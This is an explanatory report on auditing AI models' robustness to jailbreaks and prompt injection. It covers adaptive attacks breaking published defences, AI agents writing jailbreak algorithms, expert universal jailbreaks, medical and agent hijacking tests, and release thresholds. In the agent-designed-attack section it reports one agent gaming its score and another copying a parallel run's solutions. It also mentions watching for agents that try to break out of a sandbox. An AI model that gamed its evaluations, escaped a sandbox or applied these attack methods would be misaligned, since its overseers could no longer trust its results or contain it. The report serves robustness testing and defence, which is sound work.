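All of these forecasts assume the attacker doesn't learn. Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive jailbreaks, and Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adjust to the model's answers. The company's random rewordings fit this assumption, so its 44% forecast applies to someone who continues the same attack ten times as long. Someone who changes tactics after the first 50 refusals could do much better.

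Account bans work in the other direction. Suppose each attempt has a probability b of getting the attacker banned. For a request with success probability θ, the chance of a success before the ban takes effect is

θ / (θ + b − θ · b)

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (θ) and a 1% chance of triggering a ban (b), an attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned, compared with a 63% chance over 1,000 attempts without a ban. With a ban about every 100 attempts, an attacker needs about ten accounts to make 1,000 attempts. The company should therefore ask how hard it is to open ten accounts before deciding which column of the table applies. For a model with published weights, the forecasts for large numbers of attempts apply in full.

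The mix of requests also has to stay the same. Feng and colleagues stress that α and β describe one list of requests under one attack and one judge. Suppose half of the company's list is about fraud and half about hacking, and all the successes are on fraud. ASR@100 is then 53% for fraud requests and zero for hacking requests, so the overall forecast is wrong for both. Records of past use could make the mix more realistic, but they would still miss new kinds of attack.

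Rewording a request can change the risk of a harmful reply, even when the rewording isn't meant to. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in 8 million to 28%. In a subset of 100 requests, sampling the original wording 100 times produced at least one harmful reply for 11% of the requests, while sampling the most effective paraphrase 100 times did so for 61%. If an auditor tests only one wording of each request, the results may depend more on the wording than on what is being requested.

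A forecast's accuracy also depends on how accurately the judge scores the attempts. SABER's error of 1.66 points measures how well it predicts an automatic judge's future verdicts, since the same judge also scored the 10,000 attempts used as ground truth. For random text changes against Llama 3.1 8B, ASR@1,000 was 97.6% under one judge and 88.0% under the other, a gap much larger than the forecasting error.

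The company's judge wrongly flagged about 0.6% of harmless responses. If those errors were spread evenly across requests, nearly every request would show a false success within 1,000 attempts. The company should therefore fit α to successes its specialists have confirmed. Including the harmful answers the judge missed would push the forecast back up, but the specialists have found only one so far.

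## Testing the audit against stronger attackers

The forecasts for the company's assistant leave out attackers who change tactics, and the audit has not yet put an upper bound on how much better such attackers could do.

### Why a standard suite gives a lower bound

Many auditors run a fixed suite of attacks and count a request as broken if any of them succeeds. The calculation is the same as for ASR@N, with attacks in place of attempts. Adding an attack to the suite can raise the result but can't lower it. A real attacker can use everything in the suite, plus methods that nobody has published, so the suite's result is a lower bound on what the strongest attacker in the threat model could achieve. (This is true only of successes that people have confirmed.)

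To find out how loose the bound is, the auditor has to retry the requests that the suite failed on, using an attack built for this particular target, and count how many now succeed. Many new successes mean the suite was weak, but finding none is harder to interpret because the new attack may also have been weak.

### Twelve defences that looked strong

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, ran this check on 12 existing defences. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to break it, choosing among gradient search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model suggests the changes, and human attackers. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against stored attack prompts or generic attacks with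 little compute.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of the best automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check for injected instructions | MELON | 95% |
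| | Data Sentinel | over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of stored attacks, and Meta SecAlign 2%. An auditor who used only those attacks would have passed all three defenses.

Adaptive attacks beat MELON mainly by searching harder, and knowledge of the defence's design contributed less. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request. If the model takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material it was reading. The evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time without information about this design. Giving the attacker model that information raised the success rate by 19 points, to 95%.

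These rates are for an attacker with generous resources. Nasr and colleagues set no compute limit because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their search against the filters also received each filter's confidence score, which a provider can hide from real users. They kept each defence's original benchmark where they could, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. It does show that a near-zero rate on stored attacks is very weak evidence of robustness.

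### Letting AI agents design the attack

Adapting an attack to each defence normally takes a skilled researcher. *Claudini* (2026) gave part of that work to AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had a library of more than 30 white-box attacks related to GCG, the gradient search, and a script that tested each new attack with a fixed amount of compute. They wrote a new algorithm, tested it, read the results and tried again, mostly without human help.

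One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that sorts messages into safe and unsafe. On 40 harmful messages that the agents hadn't seen, the best existing attack got 47.5% past the filter, while the best algorithms from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past it. Because there were so few messages, the 32.5-point improvement has a margin of error of roughly ±20 points. The researchers also picked the best of each run's 100 versions by its score on those same messages, which inflates the agents' results somewhat. A message that gets past the filter may still not produce a jailbreak, because the model behind it may refuse.

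The other target was Meta SecAlign, one of the defences in the table above. The agents had developed their algorithms on three small, unrelated models, which they tried to make produce random tokens. On the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, the best of these algorithms diverted the model from the user's instruction in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing attack after tuning. The attack only had to make the model print a single fixed word, which is easier than steering an agent through several harmful actions.

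The agents seldom invented anything. They made most of their progress by combining published methods and adjusting their settings. Agents that started with only GCG did much worse, even with internet access. *Claudini* therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, and proposes this kind of search as the minimum test for any new defence.

Some auditors would find that difficult. The evaluation on the OpenAI filter allowed 300,000 TFLOPs per attack, about 40% of what the company's entire audit would have used on an 8-billion-parameter assistant. The method also needs the target's weights. The company has them and could run the search on its own model, but the result would overstate what an outsider can do with the same method.

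An auditor who tries this should keep some requests hidden from the agents and monitor their behavior. Late in one run, Claude began to exploit the scoring by exceeding the length limit and searching for lucky random seeds, which improved its score on the development task but not on hidden ones. Another agent, running GPT-5.5, copied solutions from a parallel run until the researchers stopped it.

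### Predicting success from the capability gap

An attack written by a language model may also fail because that model is less capable than its target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that they would not refuse to take part. For each pair, they ran four attacks, including PAIR, on 50 HarmBench requests with up to 25 attempts each, and kept the best attack's success rate.

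They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. For most targets, the success rate followed

logit(ASR) = k · [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + b

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The median values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. By this formula, an attacker that scores 62% on the test breaks 68% of requests on a target that scores 40%, 31% on an equal, and 9% on a target that scores 80%.

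Panfilov and colleagues use the curve to forecast that human testers will become less effective as models improve. They treat a person as an attacker with a score of 89.8%. The formula gives a success rate of about 30% against a target that scores 90% and 11% against one that scores 95%. The exact figures aren't very reliable, because near the top of the scale a few points on a multiple-choice test change the forecast a lot. They also acknowledge that people apply tricks learned on one request to the next, which these attacks don't do.

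The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, scores on a hard science test explain only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks from a public contest (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes robustness mostly to how much effort the developer puts into defences. This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding of Panfilov and colleagues, who gave all their targets the same safety instructions, whereas AISI compared models with different defences. Even with the same instructions, four early Llama models with heavy safety training resisted attacks far better than the curve predicts.

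Stronger models were consistently better attackers, so an auditor should use the strongest attacker model available and test again when a much better open one comes out. An auditor comparing two versions of a target has to use the same attacker on both. Replacing the model that scores responses during the attack hardly changed ASR@25 as long as a separate judge scored every response afterwards, so the auditor can use a cheaper model for that scoring.

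### Contests, bounties and expert hours

Public contests bring in attackers with ideas that the developer's staff may not have. The security company Gray Swan opened its contest platform, the Arena, in September 2024. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Contestants often broke Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break them within about a day.

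Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a $300,000 contest to attack agents through prompt injection, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The community still has about 15,000 members, but keeping them has taken effort. If the pool of capable testers shrinks, a small number of winners may be a sign of weaker contestants as well as stronger models.

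Developers can also offer bounties to outsiders who report a way past their safeguards. AISI mentions these programmes as a way to catch attacks that are already spreading online. A bounty for a universal jailbreak tests the most worrying case, because a criminal can reuse one method for many requests. But an unclaimed bounty is poor evidence of safety unless the developer knows how many skilled people tried, and for how long.

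AISI records that effort directly, as the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak. It has found one in every system it has tested. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed for requests about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours. The 10-minute jailbreak used a publicly known weakness, while the longer one required a new method. The time also varies widely between providers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, the speaker puts the range for the latest models at roughly 30 minutes to five hours.

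The 2026 figures are for hacking. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it worked on every malicious request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. For GPT-5.6, released in July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours.

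Each of these times is close to a single measurement. If an expert's chance of success were the same every hour, one success after seven hours would be compatible with an average time anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. The difference between 10 minutes and seven hours is probably real, but a difference between five and six hours wouldn't justify ranking one model above another.

### People and programs on the same target

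The GPT-5.6 tests also allow a rough comparison of human and automated attackers. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, the model got past all the safeguards and solved 10.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark. After OpenAI added further protections, the model solved none of the tasks with that jailbreak, but AISI's experts still found others.

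The 0% comes from retesting an old jailbreak, not from a new search, so it shows only that OpenAI fixed that particular attack. Unlike real attackers, AISI's testers could see the monitoring model's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the filters' verdicts as they worked. The system card gives no success rate for AISI's jailbreaks on the same benchmark, so readers can't calculate how much better the experts did. Still, OpenAI would have missed serious weaknesses if it had relied on its automated search alone.

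Nasr and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. Over 500 people took part in their online contest. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, each scenario was broken by at least one contestant, while the evolutionary search broke 69% and the stored attacks broke none. The result supports running a contest, but it doesn't show that a typical tester beats the evolutionary search.

Experts also use programs. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's team using its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts after a model refused. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. So the strongest attacker in these comparisons is an expert with good software, and "expert hours" doesn't count the software's work.

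### What each kind of test can support

Some researchers and developers consider automated suites good enough for tracking and ranking models, and there is decent evidence for this. In the comparison by Beyer and colleagues, direct prompting ranked 33 open models almost exactly as a much stronger attack did. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A difference that large is useful to a customer choosing between them.

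Yet AISI broke GPT-5.6 in every round. The tests may have covered different versions, since OpenAI fixed the reported jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected to find more like them. A result of "held" applies only to the attacks and budget used in that test.

An attack suite can't reliably track a model's robustness if the developer has trained the model on it. On OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, refusals rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The improvement is probably real, but the scores would exaggerate it if the set was built from attacks that broke older models. The defences in the table failed similarly, because training on known attacks gave little protection against new ones.

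Nasr and colleagues take the stricter position that a claim of robustness is convincing only if it has been tested with strong adaptive attacks, including human ones. The record supports them, since testing with stored attacks gave the wrong result for most of the 12 defences, and AISI has broken every system it has tested so far. Nasr and colleagues also accept that no test can prove a defence robust.

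An auditor can therefore use a suite to claim that the new version resists known attacks better than the last one. Showing that determined fraudsters can't get help from it would require adaptive testing by experts, and even then the auditor can honestly say only that the experts failed after a given amount of effort.

### Spending the budget in order

The company should run its standard suite first, so that it doesn't pay experts to find failures that templates can expose. Specialists then check the attacks that appear to have worked, and every case without a confirmed success goes to the next stage. There, the company spends its remaining money on attacks adapted to its assistant, starting with automated ones.

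The experts come last, and they should look for a universal jailbreak instead of working through the surviving requests one at a time. They should develop their method on some of the requests and then try it on the rest. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to give human testers full details of the defences. This tests the defences harder than most real attacks would, but it saves the testers expensive hours of working out how the filters behave.

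Suppose random rewordings in the invented audit have confirmed successes on 53 requests. The auditors then try eight templates and up to 20 rounds of refinement on each of the other 147, and two experts work on whatever is left.

| Stage | Effort | Requests broken so far, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewording | 20,000 attempts | 53 (26.5%) |
| Templates and refinement | up to 4,116 attempts | 80 (40%) |
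| Two experts with details of the filters | universal jailbreak after 9 hours of work | 164 (82%) |

The first row alone would have made the assistant look three times as robust as it is. The company should publish all three rows, along with the testers' experience, access and software. An expert's nine hours mean little if the reader doesn't know whether the expert could see the filter's verdicts. Ehghaghi and colleagues make the same argument for reporting compute alongside the success rate.

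If the experts find nothing, the company should still report how many hours they spent. Assuming a constant chance of success per hour, 40 hours without a success would rule out, at 95% confidence, an average time to success below about 13 hours (40/3). That figure is only a rough guide, because experts learn as they go and also run out of ideas, and it applies only to testers of similar skill.

When the company fixes a jailbreak, it should repeat the old attack to check the fix, then give the experts more hours to find another. Only the new search shows whether the assistant has become harder to break.

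## Audits of medical assistants, misuse safeguards and agents

The company in the hypothetical audit worries about people who want its assistant to help them commit crimes. If it sold the assistant to a clinic, most people who got dangerous answers would be patients and nurses who meant no harm. If it let the assistant read email and make payments, the attacker could be a stranger who never talked to it directly. Many of the same search methods work in all three settings, but the auditor needs a different success criterion for each, and usually a different judge.

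### A wrong dose without an attacker

Suppose a father asks a medical assistant how much of a painkiller he can give his small daughter, and the assistant works out a safe dose from her weight. He replies that his sister, a nurse, always gives twice as much, and the assistant agrees to the higher dose, although his remark has no bearing on what is safe for the girl. This is a robustness failure because pressure in the input led the model to do something its developer meant to prevent, even though the father wasn't trying to trick it and made no harmful request. An auditor plays the attacker only to find such failures before patients encounter them.

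Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of audit in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*. They tested 15 general and medical models, plus one more in the first test. The newest model dates from June 2025, so the failure rates are for models that are now old.

The first test used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models' median score was 86%, or 80% when the instructions allowed more than one correct option. For each model, the researchers took 100 questions it had answered correctly and had an attacker agent alter them over up to five rounds. The agent had six kinds of change to choose from:

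- replacing the correct option with a statement such as "none of the options are correct"
- inverting the question, so that it asks which treatment is *not* the best
- adding plausible wrong options
- adding an irrelevant story, such as a relative's unrelated diagnosis
- adding a misleading hint, such as a patient who insists on the wrong explanation
- changing a number to an impossible one, such as a body temperature of 48°C, which the model should point out.

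The models got a median of 94% of these questions wrong after the changes. Even the most robust, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69%.

These rates are weak evidence of how often a patient would get a wrong answer. A question counted as a failure if any of the rounds succeeded, so the measure resembles ASR@5 with an adaptive attacker, whereas patients don't search for the wording most likely to make a model fail. Inverted questions alone caused failures 60% of the time on average, but few patients ask questions that way. Pan and colleagues accept that inversion is a stress test of the model's reasoning, and classify data-entry errors and patients' misinformation as much more likely in practice.

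Their second test is closer to ordinary use. It used 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, for which doctors had written criteria such as sending the patient to an emergency department. The agent picked a criterion that the model had met and rewrote the user's message, using only irrelevant stories, misleading hints or impossible numbers. The six best models violated the criterion in 76% of cases on average. Each message was rewritten only once, so this rate doesn't build up over repeated attempts, but the agent still aimed each rewrite at a particular weakness. A clinic that wants to forecast injuries therefore also needs the failure rate on a random sample of real conversations. Since any rewording can change an answer, the auditor should include harmless rewordings as a control.

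In another test, the researchers added one misleading sentence to a clinical note, for example about a senior doctor's preference. This changed the models' recommendations on 81% of 415 questions. Changes to the patient's described identity, style of speech or emotional tone each altered recommendations on about 24%. The models answered every version five times and the researchers compared the majority answers, so chance variation explains little of these differences. Not every changed recommendation was a mistake, because a senior doctor's opinion is some evidence about the right treatment.

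The privacy test also involved users who might mean well. Its 81 requests included drafting a message that would reveal a patient's details to someone with no right to them. The models complied with 86% of the requests, and still complied with 67% when a reminder of privacy law was added to their standing instructions.

### What the doctors checked

An altered exam question may no longer have a clear answer, so a wrong response to it doesn't show that the model failed. Two doctors therefore reviewed 100 altered questions for each kind of change that could cause this problem. They judged 96% of the inverted questions valid, 97% of those with impossible numbers and 86% of those with extra options. For the HealthBench rewrites, the figures were 92% to 97%.

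The share of flawed questions among the reported failures is probably higher than these reviews suggest. The agent keeps altering a question until the software marks the model wrong, and a flawed question makes that mark more likely. The doctors should therefore also review a sample of the reported failures.

Doctors also checked the automatic judges. The HealthBench judge agreed with them on 189 of 197 responses, and the privacy judge on 186 of 200. The detector for false medical claims was less accurate, at 82%. Pan and colleagues report that such claims appeared in 63% of the commercial models' responses and 73% of the open models'. That averages 67%, yet their headline figure is 74%. They probably corrected for the detector's errors, since the formula given earlier for a judge's two error rates turns 67% into about 74%. Both figures are for prompts that had already made older models fail.

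The software is inexpensive to run. Stress-testing 100 exam questions cost $8 to $12 per model, and the 81 privacy requests cost about $5. These figures exclude the doctors' time.

A medical assistant with access to records or billing can also face real attackers. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tests medical agents against malicious users and against instructions planted by outsiders. It reports two measures that a clinic needs, the attack success rates and the agents' success at ordinary work such as planning treatment and handling insurance.

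### Why misuse audits need experts

A layperson can see that a model didn't refuse to write attack code, but can't tell whether the code would work. An automatic judge may have the same difficulty, as the earlier finding about dangerous-sounding answers with hidden errors showed. An auditor can settle some cases by running the code in a sandbox. Nobody can responsibly test weapons instructions by following them, so specialists have to judge how much the answer would help and what the user would still lack.

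Developers also test for knowledge that could be useful to a weapons maker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such test of Beam, an open-weight model that Reflection AI released in October 2026. The test has 200 questions about routine laboratory work in molecular biology. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. Beam scored 48.5%, compared with a reference score of 33% for human experts on questions in their own fields. Software can grade this test perfectly, but Reflection AI warns that the score doesn't show whether the model can help someone complete an experiment or cause harm.

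For free-form biology answers, the company used a jury of three language models. All three were among the 13 models compared, so each helped to grade its own answers. Having specialists grade a sample would show whether this affected the ranking.

### Measuring the request and the answer separately

The same knowledge often serves attackers and defenders. A port scanner, which finds the open entry points on a network, helps security teams close them and criminals get in. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) say that the people who ask AI models for such help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. All three researchers work for Scale AI, which sells red-team testing to AI developers, businesses and public bodies.

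Their method gives each conversation two scores. The first rates the user's request, and graders assign it before reading the response because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. The second rates how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. Working code brings the user closer than an explanation does, because the user no longer has to write the code and only needs to choose a target. The graders score the whole conversation, since an attacker can split a task into parts that each look harmless.

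The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. A working scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. Scale's testers also write four versions of each topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises, so refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts, with one message per conversation. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts, every closed frontier model on under 16%, and the best two on under 1%.

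A language model judged these responses and counted a violation when the response was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The same article recommends a more demanding test, in which the target writes and runs code as an agent and security experts assess what it built, but the published rates don't come from that test. The gap between 44% and 1% is too wide to be explained by a few misjudged answers, but the rates don't show how many of the 810 would have helped a real attacker. Scale sells expert testing and benefits if developers conclude that they need more of it, so a repeat by someone who doesn't sell it would be valuable.

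Oathout and colleagues argue that refusing ordinary security questions protects no one, because attackers will use a more permissive model instead. This argument is convincing for a question about how port scanners work, but weaker for advanced attacks, where the more permissive model may also be less capable.

Beam's results show a trade-off between the two kinds of error. On Reflection AI's own test, which covers many kinds of harm, the model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. During one stage of safety training, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms while answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage partly reversed both changes. An auditor who tested only harmful requests would have judged the earlier stage an improvement and the later one a setback.

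The number of people affected by each type of error depends on how many requests come from attackers. Suppose the company's assistant had Beam's error rates and received 10,000 security questions a week, 100 of them from attackers. It would help with about 11 of the attackers' requests and fail to answer about 1,830 legitimate ones. The estimate of 1,830 is probably too high, because testers choose harmless requests that look suspicious and most real questions don't. It is still a reason to include security questions, some of them alarming-sounding, in the company's test for wrong refusals.

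### How a simulated attack on an agent works

Auditors can check what an agent did. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a widely used set of simulated environments for this purpose, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The environments represent an office suite, a bank, a travel-booking service and a team chat (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

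Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task. The user might ask for a summary of unread emails, while the attacker wants the agent to send calendar entries to an outside address. The software places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in the body of an email, and runs the agent. A fixed program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent sent the calendar entries out, so the auditor doesn't need a language model to interpret the agent's reply.

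AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request. If the agent can't complete the task then, its failure to complete it during an attack isn't evidence that it resisted.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo for the tests in its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It first had to fix several bugs in the scenarios, so even deterministic checks need to be reviewed for errors. CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, it developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which the testers had not used to develop them.

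CAISI then looked at five tasks an attacker might set, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. The gain is this small because, as in the company's audit, attacks succeeded much less often in some cases than in others. The average also doesn't reflect how much damage each success would do. Running a malicious program was easy to trigger and very harmful, while the large theft of data succeeded less often but would have been far worse than an unwanted email. The company should therefore extend its separate limits for grave and petty harms to each action its agent could take.

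### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the most recent large public competition with full results. In the competition, run by Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times across 41 scenarios in which the agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

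At least one attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or 35%. A company choosing a model by the 0.5% alone would miss this. The 0.5% is also a share of all attempts, although contestants submitted only about a quarter of them for judging, so any success they didn't recognize or bother to submit counted as a failure.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed the attack in its final reply. A program checked for the action, such as marking an important email as read so that the user would miss a deadline. A language model then scored the reply for concealment. Users rarely read an agent's full record of actions, so a reply that conceals the attack may leave them unaware of any harm.

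Requiring concealment lowered the rates considerably. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro led to the harmful action, and about half of those also passed the concealment check. For Opus 4.5, the published figures imply that roughly 2% of attempts led to the harmful action, and 24% of those passed the check. Gemini would therefore have been about eight times as vulnerable as Opus if only the harmful action counted, compared with 17 times under the contest's rule.

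The right criterion depends on whether the user can undo the action. If the agent admits to a bank transfer, the customer may be able to stop it, but an admission does little good once a password has leaked. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) proposes reporting both outcomes, with

ASR = covert success rate + overt success rate

where an attack is overt if the agent's reply reveals it. A program can measure the total, but somebody or some model has to read the replies to divide it.

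After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, highlights the same pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. An auditor with little time should therefore collect stored attacks that worked on the most robust model available.

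Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to a single injection, because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But a better attacker with the same information could exceed those rates, and automated attackers have since improved.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Google DeepMind's Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that less than 1% of attacks from the Gray Swan contest succeeded against recent Gemini models. They then had a team of AI agents attack Gemini 4 Argon, without its external defences, in 100 new scenarios. The agents succeeded in 13% of the scenarios within 150 tries and in 34% within the full 320 tries allowed. When a weaker Gemini model was the attacker, it did not succeed in any scenario in the first 150 tries.

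An attack succeeded in this test if the agent called one particular tool with almost exactly the right details. The researchers used harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so that a model couldn't pass just by recognizing a crime. This isolates whether the agent follows instructions from the wrong source. Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. But the 34% figure isn't an estimate of how many thefts would succeed, because a model may refuse a bank transfer even if it accepts a request to log someone's blood pressure.

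### What changes from one audit to another

| | Medical assistant | Help with hacking or weapons | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies the pressure | Often a patient or nurse who means no harm | The user | An outsider who controls something the agent reads |
| What counts as success | A clinically wrong or unsafe answer | Help that brings the user closer to causing harm | An unwanted action, sometimes with concealment |
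| Who can judge it | Doctors, or software when the question has a fixed answer | Specialists, with a sandbox for code | Software for the action, a reader for the concealment |
| Cost per trial | About 10 cents per exam question, for up to five rounds | Under a cent for an automatic verdict on a short answer, several dollars or more for an expert's | 10 to 15 cents in prizes per contest attempt, plus computing |
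| Where automation is weakest | Deciding whether an altered case still has a right answer | Deciding whether the help would work | Deciding what the user would notice |

The $40,000 in prizes for 272,000 attempts comes to about $0.15 per attempt and $4.60 per success. Gray Swan (2025) reports that an earlier contest paid $171,800 for 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which 62,000 succeeded. That is about $0.10 per attempt and $2.80 per success. Testing agents also requires a simulated environment, which skilled staff must build and supervise. In Gray Swan's newest contest, according to Kahn, a person has to direct every agent under test, and the company watches for agents that try to break out of the sandbox.

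Automatic results are easiest to trust when software checks a plain fact, such as whether money left a simulated account, but the check covers only the actions somebody thought to include. If the company offered all three products and could afford only a few days of specialists' time, it should let programs score the agent's actions and have a person read the replies to successful attacks. Doctors could review a sample of the medical failures. Security experts should have the most time per response, because hacking responses have no answer key and running the code is only a partial check.

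## Deciding on release from the audit results

The company in the invented audit must now decide whether to release its assistant. Random rewording succeeded on 1.4% of attempts, and the earlier forecast was that someone making 1,000 attempts would succeed on about 44% of requests. Two experts then built a universal jailbreak in nine hours, which raised the share of successful requests to 82%. Whether these results rule out a release depends on how much harm the company will accept, which it should have decided before testing began.

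### Setting a pass mark

A developer who sees the audit results before setting a limit can nearly always find one that the results meet. An honest limit is easier to set by starting with how much harm is acceptable and working back to a percentage. Suppose the company expects 10 million conversations a day and that one in 10,000 will be an attack of the kind it tested, or 1,000 attacks a day. If its managers agree before the audit to accept at most 25 harmful replies a day from these attacks, the limit is a success rate of 2.5% per attempt.

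At a rate of 1.4%, the assistant would give about 14 harmful replies a day, well under the limit. But that rate leaves out harmful replies that the judge missed, and counting them raises the best estimate to 1.9%, or 19 replies a day. The upper end of the 95% interval, which also allows for the judge's precision and the choice of requests, is about 4%, or 40 replies a day. The assistant fails because this upper end is over the limit, even though the best estimate is under it.

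The company could change this result without making any new attempts, because most of the uncertainty comes from responses that nobody has read. If the specialists read 2,000 unflagged responses instead of 200 and found two with usable help, the estimate would fall to 1.5% and the upper end to about 2%, so the assistant would pass. Companies therefore have more reason to test carefully under a rule based on the upper end than under one based on the point estimate, which an assistant can pass because a small audit happened to find little.

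How wide the interval should be depends on which mistake is worse. Let p be the probability that the true rate is over the limit, L the loss from a wrong release and D the loss from a needless delay. Releasing has the lower expected loss when

p · L < (1 − p) · D, or p < D / (D + L)

If a wrong release would do nine times as much damage as a needless delay, the company should release when p, the probability that release would be wrong, is below 10%. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% above its upper end, so a company that requires the whole interval to be under the limit is treating a wrong release as 39 times as bad as a needless delay. This reads the interval as a statement of probability, which is roughly right for a large sample. That requirement seems too strict for refund scams and perhaps too lenient for attacks on a power grid. Delay can also do harm if the new version resists attacks better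 than the one it replaces, because the weaker version stays in use while the company waits.

### Which figure matters for which harm

For frequent, minor harms, the company should look at the 14 replies a day. If those replies led to an average of $200 in fraud each, the losses would be about $1 million a year, and halving the success rate would cut them by half.

The daily average matters much less when a single success could be catastrophic. Suppose a fix cut the success rate on every request to a tenth of what it was. It would remove 90% of the scams, taking the company from 14 harmful replies a day to one or two. But a determined attacker's 1,000 attempts would achieve what 100 achieve now, so this attacker's success would fall only from 44% of requests to about 27%. An attacker planning one disaster may need only one of those requests to succeed.

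Even the 44% assumes an attacker who never changes tactics. For the gravest harms, the company should therefore also set a minimum for the effort a skilled attacker needs. Suppose the company requires that finding a universal jailbreak take an average of at least 40 expert hours. If experts find one after nine hours, the true average could be as low as two and a half, so the assistant clearly fails. After a repair, experts would have to search for about 120 hours without success before the company could claim an average of at least 40 with 95% confidence.

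Separate limits for different harms are also useful because developers don't protect against all harms equally. *State of Jailbreaks* describes one model that AISI's testers took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Uneven protection can be a sensible use of a developer's effort, but a single pooled limit would hide it.

### Arguing that a release is safe

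The attack success rate is only one factor in how much harm a release would do. The harm also depends on what the model can do for someone who gets past its safeguards, how many people try, and how long a jailbreak keeps working. A safety case combines these factors in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe.

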